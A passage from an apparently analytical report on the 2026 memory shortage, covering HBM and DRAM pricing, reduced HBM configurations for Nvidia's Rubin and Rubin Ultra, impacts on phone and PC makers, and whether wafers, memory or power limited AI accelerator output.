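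HBM was a good business. SK hynix, the company most dependent on it, reported an operating margin of 80% across all its products for the third quarter. The company was also increasing production at its new M15X factory to supply more HBM4.

In November TrendForce forecast that the average HBM price would rise by 122% in 2027, to $3.70 per gigabit, with HBM4 at $3 to $5.50. It expected ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising more slowly, by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

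If ordinary DRAM starts from the table's third-quarter price and follows the middle of those ranges, it will average about $2.64 per gigabit in 2027. The HBM price multiple would then be 1.4. At a trade ratio of three, an HBM wafer would bring in a little under half as much revenue as an ordinary DRAM wafer, up from an estimated 0.3 times as much in late 2026. HBM would have to sell for about $7.90 per gigabit to match ordinary DRAM's revenue per wafer, before counting the cost of stacking.

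The gap would close faster if ordinary DRAM became cheaper. Counterpoint expects smaller price increases than TrendForce does in early 2027, and stable prices around mid-year. Because the memory market has a long history of crashes, a manufacturer may reasonably accept less per wafer for HBM that a customer has already agreed to buy.

### Whether HBM caused the DRAM shortage

Jishnu and Ansari attribute the shortage of conventional DRAM to memory makers diverting production to HBM. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) likewise said in June that the focus on HBM was limiting conventional DRAM capacity.

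The effect is large over several years. TrendForce estimated that HBM made up 2% of DRAM bits in 2023, which at a trade ratio of three is about 6% of wafers. If HBM's share of wafers had stayed at 6% instead of reaching 22%, the same factories could make about a fifth more ordinary DRAM at the end of 2026. This estimate somewhat overstates the loss, because manufacturers built some of that capacity for HBM and might not have built it otherwise.

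HBM is a less convincing explanation for the sudden price rise in 2026. About three-quarters of the increase in its share of wafers since 2023 had happened by the end of 2025, before the record first-quarter price rise. With a trade ratio of three, the further move from 18% to 22% of wafers reduces total bits by about 3%. Without that shift, DRAM shipments might have grown by roughly 7% over the year to the third quarter instead of 4%.

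Demand from servers grew by at least a similar amount. In October 2025 TrendForce expected server shipments to rise by around 4% in 2026. By March 2026 Micron expected growth in the low teens, with both AI and traditional servers held back by a lack of memory. It also expected data centres to use more than half of the industry's bits for the first time. If about 40% of all DRAM bits go into servers' ordinary memory, nine extra percentage points of server growth add about 3.5% to total DRAM demand, before counting the increase in memory per server.

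TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributes the sharp rise in conventional DRAM prices to orders from cloud companies. These companies had begun adding general-purpose servers alongside their AI servers, so they were buying ordinary memory modules in many sizes as well as HBM. In the autumn, as more server processors became available, they ordered still more memory to go with them, partly to run AI agents, according to 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026).

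AI therefore accounts for more of the shortage than HBM does. If manufacturers had stopped expanding HBM at the end of 2025, cloud companies would still have wanted much more DDR5 than they could get. Stockpiling made the shortage worse. TrendForce described cloud companies building DDR5 inventories in late 2025. A year later, 蘇 reported that PC makers were still buying actively despite weak sales because they expected supply to remain tight.

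Supply was slow to respond partly because of the previous slump. Memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, all three manufacturers lost money on memory, and Micron and SK hynix cut their investment sharply. A memory factory takes years to plan and build, so the projects they postponed could not supply wafers in 2026, and there was little spare capacity when demand rose.

Slower growth in the number of bits per wafer also contributed. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that DRAM density once doubled every 18 months, which is growth of nearly 60% a year. At the pace of the past decade, it grows by only about 7% a year. If demand for bits grows by 20% in a year and density by 7%, manufacturers need 12% more wafers. At the old rate, they could have met the same demand with fewer wafers than before. The slowdown began long before 2026, so it did not start the shortage, but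 it meant manufacturers could no longer rely on density gains, which had been their easiest way to relieve one.

HBM's growth used wafers that would have eased the shortage, but server orders were the more immediate cause of the price rise. The two effects are hard to separate further because the same few cloud companies drove most of the HBM growth and most of the server orders.

### Phones and PCs

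Phone and PC makers had to compete with the largest cloud companies for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND will take 47% of those companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is doubtful. TrendForce expected total spending to rise by 50%, so spending on everything except memory would have to fall by about 9%, yet in November it forecast that AI chip shipments would rise by 54%. Deloitte cites projections that memory will take roughly 30% of data-centre investment in 2026 and 36% in 2027. By either estimate, cloud companies were willing to pay prices that makers of cheap devices could not pass on to their customers.

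HP told investors in February that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building its PCs, compared with 15% to 18% the previous quarter. If other costs stayed the same, the cost of building a PC rose by more than 25%. A 32 GB memory kit that sold for $392 in August had cost $110 to $140 a year before. The research firm Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

Phone sales fell further. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC forecast a 16.7% drop in shipments in 2026 and an average phone price of $581, up 27.6%. That drop is slightly larger than the one SemiAnalysis forecast in March for all consumer devices, but much smaller than the one Patel suggested for phones. Total spending on phones would still rise by about 6%. The higher average price probably reflects both the disappearance of cheap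 models and higher prices for the same phone.

Memory remained tight for phone makers despite the fall in sales, because memory manufacturers kept moving capacity from phones to servers. 蘇 reported in October that phone makers' allocations were still tight even as they cut production, and that PC makers might receive less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. TrendForce expects phone shipments to fall by another 7.8% in 2027 and laptop shipments by 10.6%, while server shipments rise by 21%.

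Other industries that depend on DRAM were also worried. In June 2026, an industry coalition urged the Trump administration to take urgent action, concerned that AI data centres' use of memory could raise prices for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*).

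## Building accelerators with less memory

The same memory wafers can supply more accelerators if each one uses less HBM. Designs vary considerably in how much they use. AMD lists 432 GB of HBM4 for its MI455X, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). That is 50% more than the 288 GB in Nvidia's Rubin.

In March 2026 Nvidia planned to give Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin due in the second half of 2027, up to 1 TB of memory. By August it was reportedly testing versions with 192 GB and 256 GB, less than Rubin has.

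### From 1 TB to 192 GB

At its GTC conference in March, Nvidia showed a Rubin Ultra tray with four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* had earlier described a plan to put the memory in 16 stacks. Each stack would then hold 64 GB, or 16 layers of 4 GB dies. With 12 layers per stack, the same package would hold 768 GB.

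It is unclear when Nvidia gave up on 16-high stacks. Wccftech reported that the company was scaling back an original 16-high design, but TrendForce says 12-high HBM4E had been the baseline from 2025 until mid-2026. If TrendForce is right, the 1 TB figure may already have been out of date when Nvidia showed the tray.

In early August, TrendForce reported that Nvidia was also considering 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4. The same month, the technology news site The Information published Liu's *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*. According to a summary of that story in 권's (2026) *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, Nvidia had tested at least three samples with different amounts of memory in the preceding weeks. Tom's Hardware adds that some versions had fewer than 16 stacks, and that SemiAnalysis had already raised the possibility of a memory downgrade.

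The two reported capacities fit a package with eight stacks, as many as Rubin has. The table shows what TrendForce's four options would provide in such a package, assuming 3 GB dies for HBM4, 4 GB dies for HBM4E and 2,048 connections per stack for both. The bandwidths are based on the speeds TrendForce expects, which are 14 to 16 gigabits per second per connection for HBM4E and 11 to 12 for an improved HBM4.

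| Option | One stack | Eight stacks | DRAM dies | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-high HBM4E | 48 GB | 384 GB | 96 | 29–33 TB/s |
| 8-high HBM4E | 32 GB | 256 GB | 64 | 29–33 TB/s |
| 12-high HBM4 | 36 GB | 288 GB | 96 | 23–25 TB/s |
| 8-high HBM4 | 24 GB | 192 GB | 64 | 23–25 TB/s |

Comparing 192 GB with 1 TB probably exaggerates the cut, because the 1 TB was for a package with four compute dies. If the eight-stack version has two, the comparable figure is 512 GB, and the cut is a little over 60%, not 80%.

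TrendForce believes that Nvidia's first priority for Rubin Ultra is faster memory connections, followed by shipping more GPUs. It expects any memory cut to come from using fewer layers per stack. Wang reported in September, in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (2026), that Nvidia was moving towards 8-high stacks. Together, these accounts suggest 256 GB of HBM4E if the new memory passes its tests in time, and 192 GB of HBM4 otherwise. In *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026), TrendForce expected tests in the second half of 2026 to settle the question.

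The current Rubin may be changing too. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia asked Samsung and SK hynix to make 8-high stacks a larger share of the HBM4 they supply for it. TrendForce reported that several cloud companies were also considering using less HBM in their next in-house accelerators.

### What Nvidia has confirmed

Nvidia has not publicly confirmed a memory cut for Rubin Ultra. In reply to a report that Rubin Ultra's rack would be late, it told Tom's Hardware that "our roadmap is intact". Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the delay, as *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* in Tom's Hardware pointed out, and it did not address memory. According to 권, Nvidia had agreed to develop HBM4 and HBM4E with SK hynix in several configurations, which would let it postpone its decision on memory.

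Nvidia has confirmed a cut in Rubin's memory bandwidth. Its preliminary June datasheet gives 22 TB per second for each GPU, but by late October its product page listed 19.2 TB per second, nearly 13% less. The total for a rack of 72 GPUs fell from 1,580 to 1,400 TB per second, while memory capacity stayed at 288 GB per GPU.

Nvidia did not announce the change, which Amir (2026) called a quiet edit in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia told Wccftech on 29 October that the earlier figures were "preliminary architectural targets" and the new ones were "what the system sustains at qualified, volume production".

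Each of Rubin's memory connections now must carry about 9.4 gigabits per second instead of 10.7, so memory makers can sell Nvidia some stacks that would have failed at the higher speed. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* blamed suppliers' manufacturing limits for an earlier reported cut to about 20 TB per second. Wccftech blamed poor base dies from Micron and SK hynix. Nvidia did not name a cause, but its reference to volume production is consistent with a supply problem. Rubin's total bandwidth is still well above the 13 TB per second that Nvidia was aiming for in March 2025.

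One Rubin product, the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 server, has lost capacity as well as bandwidth. Its HBM capacity fell from 2.3 TB to 2.0 TB and its memory bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB per second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The new capacity is about 250 GB per GPU.

Nexithon Technologies infers that each GPU in this server has seven 36 GB stacks instead of eight, for a total of 252 GB. But five 12-high and three 8-high stacks would also total 252 GB. If all eight stacks ran at 8 gigabits per second per connection, the server would have a bandwidth of 131 TB per second, almost exactly the new figure. This mix would also fit the reports that Nvidia wanted more 8-high HBM4. The published totals aren't enough to determine which configuration is right.

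### More accelerators from the same dies

A Rubin with eight 12-high stacks contains 96 DRAM dies, and one with eight 8-high stacks would contain 64. With 9.6 million dies, Nvidia could equip 100,000 Rubins with the taller stacks or 150,000 with the shorter ones. The total memory would be the same, but the total bandwidth would be 50% higher with the shorter stacks, because a stack has the same number of connections whatever its height.

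The gain could be larger in practice, since a stack with fewer layers is less likely to fail. If each layer succeeds 98% of the time, the same DRAM dies would equip about 63% more GPUs with 8-high stacks than with 12-high ones. But each extra stack needs another base die. Micron makes its own HBM4 base dies, so it needs 13 dies for a 12-high stack and 9 for an 8-high one. The same amount of silicon therefore makes only about 44% more stacks, before counting failures.

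The extra GPUs would also need 50% more logic dies and packaging, so shorter stacks raise output only when HBM supply is what limits it. If Nvidia ran out of N3 wafers first, it would have the same number of GPUs, each with less memory, and some HBM left over.

SK hynix gave much the same explanation on its earnings call of 28 October. Management said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply and had to build more accelerators from a limited amount, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Management described lower stacks as a way to get more stacks from the same total capacity. It did not name the customers, although the question followed media reports about Nvidia.

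SK hynix added that customers who switch from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E get back much of the lost capacity, because each die holds more. With the die capacities assumed above, a stack's capacity would fall from 36 GB to 32 GB, or 11%, while using a third fewer dies. The wafer saving depends on the area of the new dies. Micron's process for HBM4E fits 30% more bits into the same area, so if nothing else changed, a 4 GB die would be only about 3% larger than a 3 GB one, and nearly all of the saving would remain.

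The company had a reason to play down the change, because investors worried that shorter stacks would reduce its sales. It said that its view of long-term HBM demand had not changed, and that supplying the same number of bits in shorter stacks requires more base dies and assembly work. The second point is correct, so shorter stacks move some of the pressure from DRAM wafers to stacking and testing.

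### Shortage, heat, delays or cost

The change may have other explanations. Wang's August report mentions heat and packaging yield as well as the availability of memory. In September, Wang attributed the change to the rising cost of memory, which made bandwidth efficiency more important. TrendForce emphasises that 12-high HBM4E might not pass its tests or reach good yields in time.

Delays to HBM4E explain why Nvidia would test Rubin Ultra with the older HBM4, but not why it would test the 8-high version when 12-high HBM4 was already in mass production. SK hynix said in October that its 12-high shipments were on schedule.

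Heat and yield are better explanations for using fewer layers. A shorter stack is easier to cool and wastes fewer DRAM dies if the package fails. But Nvidia must have known about both problems when it planned stacks of 12 or 16 layers, and it was already making Rubins with 12. It could have learned more once it built samples of Rubin Ultra, since Wccftech reported problems with yields and package warping.

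The outlook for memory had worsened by August, when TrendForce expected the DRAM shortage to limit the wafers available for HBM throughout 2027. The shortage also means higher prices. Cutting 96 GB would save $2,300 to $4,200 per GPU at the $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that TrendForce later forecast for HBM4 in 2027. Nvidia's best accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so being able to sell 50% more of them would be worth much more than that saving.

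A shortage is therefore the most convincing reason for 8-high stacks, though heat and yield favor them too. This explanation also fits TrendForce's account of Nvidia's priorities. Removing layers reduces capacity but not the speed of each connection, so Nvidia can ship more GPUs while keeping the speed it most wants from Rubin Ultra.

### Running a large model with less memory

The main drawback is that a large model has to be spread over more chips. Nvidia's product page includes an example with a model of 2 trillion weights and conversations of 128,000 tokens. At 4 bits per weight, the weights take up 1,000 GB. The size of the key-value cache depends on the model's design. If the cache takes up 1 GB for about every 32,000 tokens, as DeepSeek R1's does, each conversation needs 4 GB.

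The table shows how many conversations fit in HBM at once when the GPUs share one copy of the weights. It excludes the memory that software needs for other purposes.

| GPUs | HBM per GPU | Total HBM | Left for caches | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 288 GB | 1,152 GB | 152 GB | 38 |
| 6 | 192 GB | 1,152 GB | 152 GB | 38 |
| 8 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB | 326 |
| 8 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | 536 GB | 134 |
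| 12 | 192 GB | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB | 326 |
| 72 | 288 GB | 20,736 GB | 19,736 GB | 4,934 |
| 72 | 192 GB | 13,824 GB | 12,824 GB | 3,206 |

With a third less memory per GPU, the smallest group of GPUs that can run the model grows from four to six. A group of eight can handle 59% fewer conversations, because the weights take up as much room as before and only the caches shrink. A full rack of 72 loses only 35%, because the weights take up a small part of its memory. Operators with small servers would therefore lose a larger share of their capacity than those who spread a model across a rack.

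Twelve GPUs with 192 GB each contain as many DRAM dies as eight with 288 GB. The twelve can hold the same number of conversations in memory and have 50% more bandwidth and computing power, so the smaller memory may be an advantage for an operator who can get the extra GPUs.

But GPUs that share a model must constantly exchange results, and the links between them are much slower than their memory. Nvidia's product page lists 3 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth. The June datasheet listed 3.6 TB per second, so Nvidia has made it slightly harder to spread a model over many chips.

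Extra GPUs need electricity. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubins, so an operator with a fixed power supply could not install 50% more. With 192 GB in each GPU, the site would have about 7.7 million GB of HBM instead of 11.5 million. Shorter stacks may therefore be better for Nvidia, which can sell more GPUs, than for a customer who is short of power. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, suggested that cloud companies might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

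The cut in Rubin's bandwidth lowers the maximum speed for a single user of the 70-billion-weight model from 157 tokens per second to 137. Work that depends less on memory, such as reading a long prompt, should slow down less. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia says the independent benchmarks it has published were already run at the lower bandwidth, so buyers who relied on them should see no further loss.

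HBM4's advantage over DDR5 in bandwidth per wafer also shrinks slightly. Rubin now gets about 200 GB per second from each DRAM die, so at a trade ratio of four, a wafer of HBM4 provides about six times as much bandwidth as a wafer of DDR5, down from seven.

### Substitutes for HBM

Operators can make the key-value cache smaller by storing its numbers with fewer bits. If a conversation took 2 GB instead of 4 GB, eight GPUs with 192 GB each could hold 268 conversations instead of 134, still fewer than the 326 that fit on eight GPUs with 288 GB each and no compression. Storing the numbers less precisely can make the model's answers worse. The possible saving varies between models, and DeepSeek R1 already uses a compact form of cache. Compressing the cache doesn't shrink the weights, but operators can compress those in a similar way.

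Another approach is to move caches out of HBM when the GPU does not need them. Nexithon Technologies cites tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, in which most Rubin configurations moved caches to the host processor's memory. In sessions with AI agents, an average of 97% of the tokens in each request were repeated from the previous request, so keeping the cache avoids a lot of repeated computation.

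The link to the host processor carries 1.8 TB per second for every two GPUs, about a twentieth of their combined HBM bandwidth. That is fast enough to retrieve a 4 GB cache in a few milliseconds, but far too slow to reread every cache for each token. This approach also uses LPDDR5X, which was in short supply too. With host memory halved, as TrendForce reported, each GPU would have 384 GB of it. Solid-state drives are slower but can hold more, and SK hynix said in October that it was expanding its supply of drives suited to storing caches.

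HBM's speed is largely wasted during prefill, when the accelerator reads the prompt. Nvidia designed Rubin CPX, a separate chip for this phase, with 128 GB of GDDR7 and 2 TB per second of memory bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis, it has about 60% of the standard Rubin's computing power for 4-bit numbers but less than a tenth of its memory bandwidth.

At a wafer ratio of 1.7 for GDDR7 and three to four for HBM, the memory in a Rubin CPX takes between a fifth and a quarter of the wafer capacity that a standard Rubin's HBM needs. The CPX can't replace a standard Rubin for generating text, so an operator would still need HBM for that phase. It is also uncertain how much Nvidia will use the idea. Nvidia (2026) did not list Rubin CPX among the rack types when it announced the Vera Rubin platform in March.

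That list did include racks of Groq 3 chips, which rely on SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor die. Each chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB per second, according to Mujtaba of Wccftech. Each chip thus has nearly eight times Rubin's memory bandwidth but less than a five-hundredth of its capacity. The weights of the 2-trillion-weight model would fill 2,000 of these chips, before counting any caches.

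Nvidia therefore sells the Groq racks as a companion to Rubin. It projects that the combination will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion weights, but this is the company's own best-case figure. SRAM is made on logic wafers, so it avoids the DRAM wafer shortage, but it needs far more silicon per bit than DRAM. It is useful when an operator will pay for very fast answers, but much less useful for storing large amounts of data.

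Nvidia is also trying to get more bandwidth from each stack. In August it announced NVHBM, which moves the memory controller, the circuit that manages access to the memory, from the processor into the HBM base die. Nvidia expects up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and plans to use the technology in its future GPUs. With the full 30%, seven stacks would provide about as much bandwidth as nine standard ones. A designer who needed speed more than capacity could then use fewer stacks, though the weights and caches would still have to fit in them.

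## Whether the shortages held down accelerator output in 2026

Chip companies sold far more AI computing power in 2026 than in 2025, but less than their customers asked for. In March, SemiAnalysis made the stronger claim that shortages of particular inputs, N3 wafers first and memory second, held down output. That is harder to test, because sales can fall short of orders for many reasons and companies rarely say which part they ran out of. The evidence for the claim is fairly good for Google and more mixed for Nvidia.

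### How much sales grew

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the three months to 25 January 2026. Its revenue for the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, 70% more. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, up 110% from a year earlier.

Revenue also rises when chips become more expensive, so Epoch AI measures sales in computing power. It converts each chip to a number of H100s by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. By this measure, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The total also includes China's Huawei. Nvidia and Google made up 87% of it, so whether the shortages held down accelerator output depends mostly on those two companies.

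The computing power of Google's TPU shipments seems to have barely grown in the first half of 2026 and then doubled in the third quarter. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of two million H100s. The second-quarter figure was therefore about one million, hardly more than at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction.

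Much less is known about Amazon, and Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for that company. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of how many Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed some volumes. AMD's largest new order came from OpenAI. AMD had agreed to start supplying the first gigawatt of its MI450 accelerators in the second half of 2026, according to AIMultiple.

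The computing power sold industry-wide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold (Jason Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), which suggests that newer chips do more useful work for the same peak speed. Growth this fast is compatible with a severe shortage, because demand may have grown even faster.

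### Results against forecasts

In November 2025 Nvidia expected about $500 billion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin between early 2025 and the end of 2026, according to a summary of its *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. It has almost certainly beaten that. Its reported figures and growth rates imply about $425 billion of data-centre revenue in the six quarters from May 2025 to October 2026. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, which has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If data centres keep their share of revenue, the seven-quarter total will be about $545 billion. That total includes a small amount from older products but omits the first three months covered by the $500 billion forecast.

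Nvidia also did better than it forecast in August. The table compares the forecasts from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) with what it reported in November.

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, August to October | $108 billion (forecast) | $115.8 billion |
| Rubin's share of data-centre revenue | about 20% (forecast) | about 19% |
| Gross margin | 74% (forecast) | 74.8% |
| Revenue growth in the year to January 2028 | about 70% (forecast) | about 75% (new forecast) |

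Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The August forecast had implied about the same amount, so nearly all of the unexpected revenue came from other products, probably mostly Blackwell. Nvidia could supply several billion dollars' worth of extra Blackwells within a quarter, but not extra Rubins. That fits N3 wafers and HBM4 being in shorter supply than the older N5 wafers and HBM3E, though a new product is also harder to produce in volume.

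Rubin will probably miss even TrendForce's lower April forecast of 22% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026. If Rubin supplied half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from November to January, it would make up only about a fifth of the full fiscal year's. Each Rubin brings in more revenue than a Blackwell, so Rubin's share of GPUs shipped would be smaller than its share of revenue. Nvidia sold more in total than it had forecast, but probably fewer Rubins than outside analysts had expected.

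Google may have missed its 2026 production target. The blog VoxBooster says the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes reported that Google cut the target from about 4 million TPUs to 3 million. This is weak evidence by itself, but the lower number fits You's estimates much better. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million TPUs in the second and third quarters together. If it shipped as many in the first quarter as in the second, it would need to ship 1.2 million in the fourth to reach 3 million for the year, or 2.2 million to reach 4 million.

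### Why orders overstate the shortage

In August Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in the year to January 2028, but that supply allowed growth of only about 70%. At that rate, Nvidia would meet 85% of demand. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised the growth forecast to 75%. It would then meet about 88% of demand, provided demand had not risen too. These figures are for 2027, and Nvidia gave no similar estimate for 2026.

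Memory makers described a much larger gap. SK hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply, and Micron has said it could meet only half to two-thirds of some major customers' demand. Both companies benefit when buyers and investors believe memory is scarce, and their statements could exaggerate the shortage even if they are accurate.

Suppose an accelerator designer needs 90 stacks of HBM, and each of three memory makers can supply 30. The designer fears it will receive too few, so it asks each maker for 60. All three can truthfully report that requests are twice their supply, even though the designer gets everything it needs.

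Rationing also encourages buyers to order more than they need when the shortage is real. If suppliers fill the same fraction of every order, a buyer who expects to receive half will order twice what it needs. When every buyer does this, the fraction falls, which gives each of them a reason to order even more next time. Orders can therefore keep rising without any change in need. TSMC tried to correct for this by checking its customers' finances and construction sites.

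SK hynix has instead signed long-term agreements, usually for five years, with 14 customers, including deposits to ensure that purchase plans become real orders, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. They are firmer evidence of demand than the requests, because a buyer who has paid a deposit loses money by asking for too much. SK hynix also said it had effectively sold out of DRAM and HBM until 2029, but 董 reports that this includes volumes it was still negotiating.

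Nvidia's demand figures have a different weakness. Some of its customers rely on its money. By August, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories and was guaranteeing some of their data-centre costs. It expected about a quarter of the following year's business to come from laboratories it supports financially. These customers want the chips, but they might not be able to pay for as many without that support.

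### Which input was missing

The best evidence that a particular shortage reduced output concerns Google. TrendForce reported in May that scarce 3-nanometre capacity was delaying Google's chips. Dylan Patel gave a similar explanation in March, saying that Google had asked TSMC for more wafers too late. You's estimates of weak growth in the first half of the year and the reported cut in Google's target fit both accounts, though VoxBooster gives no reason for the cut. A change of TPU generation could also have slowed shipments for a few months.

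Google had plenty of customers for its TPUs. In late October, OpenAI said it planned to buy them, Oracle agreed to rent them out, and Anthropic disclosed that about $400 billion of its computing commitments were tied to them (Parekh, 2026, *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*).

The case of Rubin is less clear, because TrendForce blamed only part of its delay on HBM4. A rough estimate suggests that the total supply of wafers was not the main problem in Rubin's first quarter. Nvidia puts its revenue at about $40 billion per gigawatt of Rubin data centre, and a gigawatt runs about 400,000 Rubins, so $20 billion of revenue corresponds to about 200,000 Rubins. By Patel's figures, those Rubins and their companion chips would need about 27,500 N3 wafers, or 7% of TSMC's N3 output in the last quarter of 2025. Their HBM would be about 5% of average quarterly HBM demand in 2026.

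Those shares are small enough that Nvidia could probably have obtained more of both if everything else had been ready. The modest start was more likely due to the difficulty of getting HBM4 to run fast enough, passing tests and assembling a new kind of rack. By October, HBM4 had become a less convincing explanation. SK hynix said that its HBM4 yields had exceeded its plan, though a supplier would be reluctant to admit that they had fallen short. Nvidia also cut Rubin's listed bandwidth, which made usable HBM4 easier to supply.

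Nvidia has avoided saying which input is scarcest. On the August call, an analyst asked Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, to rank the shortages of DRAM, foundry wafers, and power and buildings. Huang replied that "our entire supply chain is challenged". His answer is weak evidence about the ranking, because a company that publicly names its scarcest part gives that part's supplier more leverage in price talks.

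CIO Dive reported that Nvidia expected the memory bottleneck to last until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, but according to the transcript, Kress said that "supply" would remain a bottleneck, without limiting this to memory. Her remarks about memory were mostly about its price. She said that "extreme pricing conditions" would help push Nvidia's gross margin down from 75% to 71–72% by January. On revenue of $130 billion, that drop is $4 billion to $5 billion of gross profit in one quarter. Higher memory prices clearly cost Nvidia money, but they don't show how many more accelerators it could have built with more memory.

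### What H100 rents add

Rental prices avoid the problem of inflated orders because a customer pays for every GPU hour it reserves. Patel said in March that AI laboratories had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. He put the cost of owning an H100 at about $1.40 an hour, averaged over five years.

Such rents are high for a chip two generations older than Rubin. Patel estimated that an H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, and that competition from Blackwell would lower the rent to around $1 in 2026 if the newest chips were freely available. In April SemiAnalysis launched an index of H100 rents on one-year contracts in an article titled *The Great GPU Shortage*.

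The rent figures come from the same firm as the claim they support, so they are not fully independent evidence. Patel also quoted the highest price he knew of, not an average. And an H100 can become more valuable without a silicon shortage, because newer AI models generate more revenue on the same hardware. But better models would not raise the rent by much if customers could easily get newer, faster chips instead.

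High rents for H100s don't show whether N3 wafers or HBM were in short supply. Rent also covers the building and electricity, so a shortage of either would raise it too. The length of the contracts is more informative. An operator with plenty of new chips but too little power would want to replace its H100s with GPUs that do much more work per watt, and would have little reason to commit its electricity to the H100s for another two or three years. Long contracts therefore suggest that new chips were scarce, although operators may also have kept H100s in some older buildings because those buildings can't cool newer racks.

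### Power and buildings as the real limit

Accelerators need electricity and data centres, which take years to plan. Huang said in August that customers often had to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Patel said in March that several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, were behind schedule on some data centres. Nvidia had begun to secure sites itself, including one with SoftBank Energy that should provide 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI.

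These delays affect when operators can use accelerators more than how many the industry can make. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered, even if they are still waiting for a data centre. A lack of power would reduce shipments only if customers postponed deliveries, and Nvidia's results show no clear sign of that. Its inventory rose to $32 billion in July, but the company attributed this to preparations for Rubin, and sales in the next quarter exceeded its forecast. According to Kerravala, cloud companies got Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time Blackwell took, so they evidently had places ready for at least the first ones.

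Comparing chip sales with new data-centre capacity is less conclusive. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2027 should be about $390 billion. At $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin, that corresponds to about 15 gigawatts of equipment. If other companies' accelerators use electricity in proportion to their computing power, the worldwide total is about 23 gigawatts. Patel expected the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and other countries were building too. New sites and new chips therefore seem to have been roughly in balance. Some places may still have been short of power, but the comparison does not suggest that power was the main limit everywhere.

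SK hynix cited forecasts that in 2027 the power capacity secured for data centres would grow by more than 100% and cloud companies' capital spending by more than 60%. Some approved sites will be late, but if the forecasts are right, the supply of power will not fall further behind the supply of chips.

### Who gained by committing early

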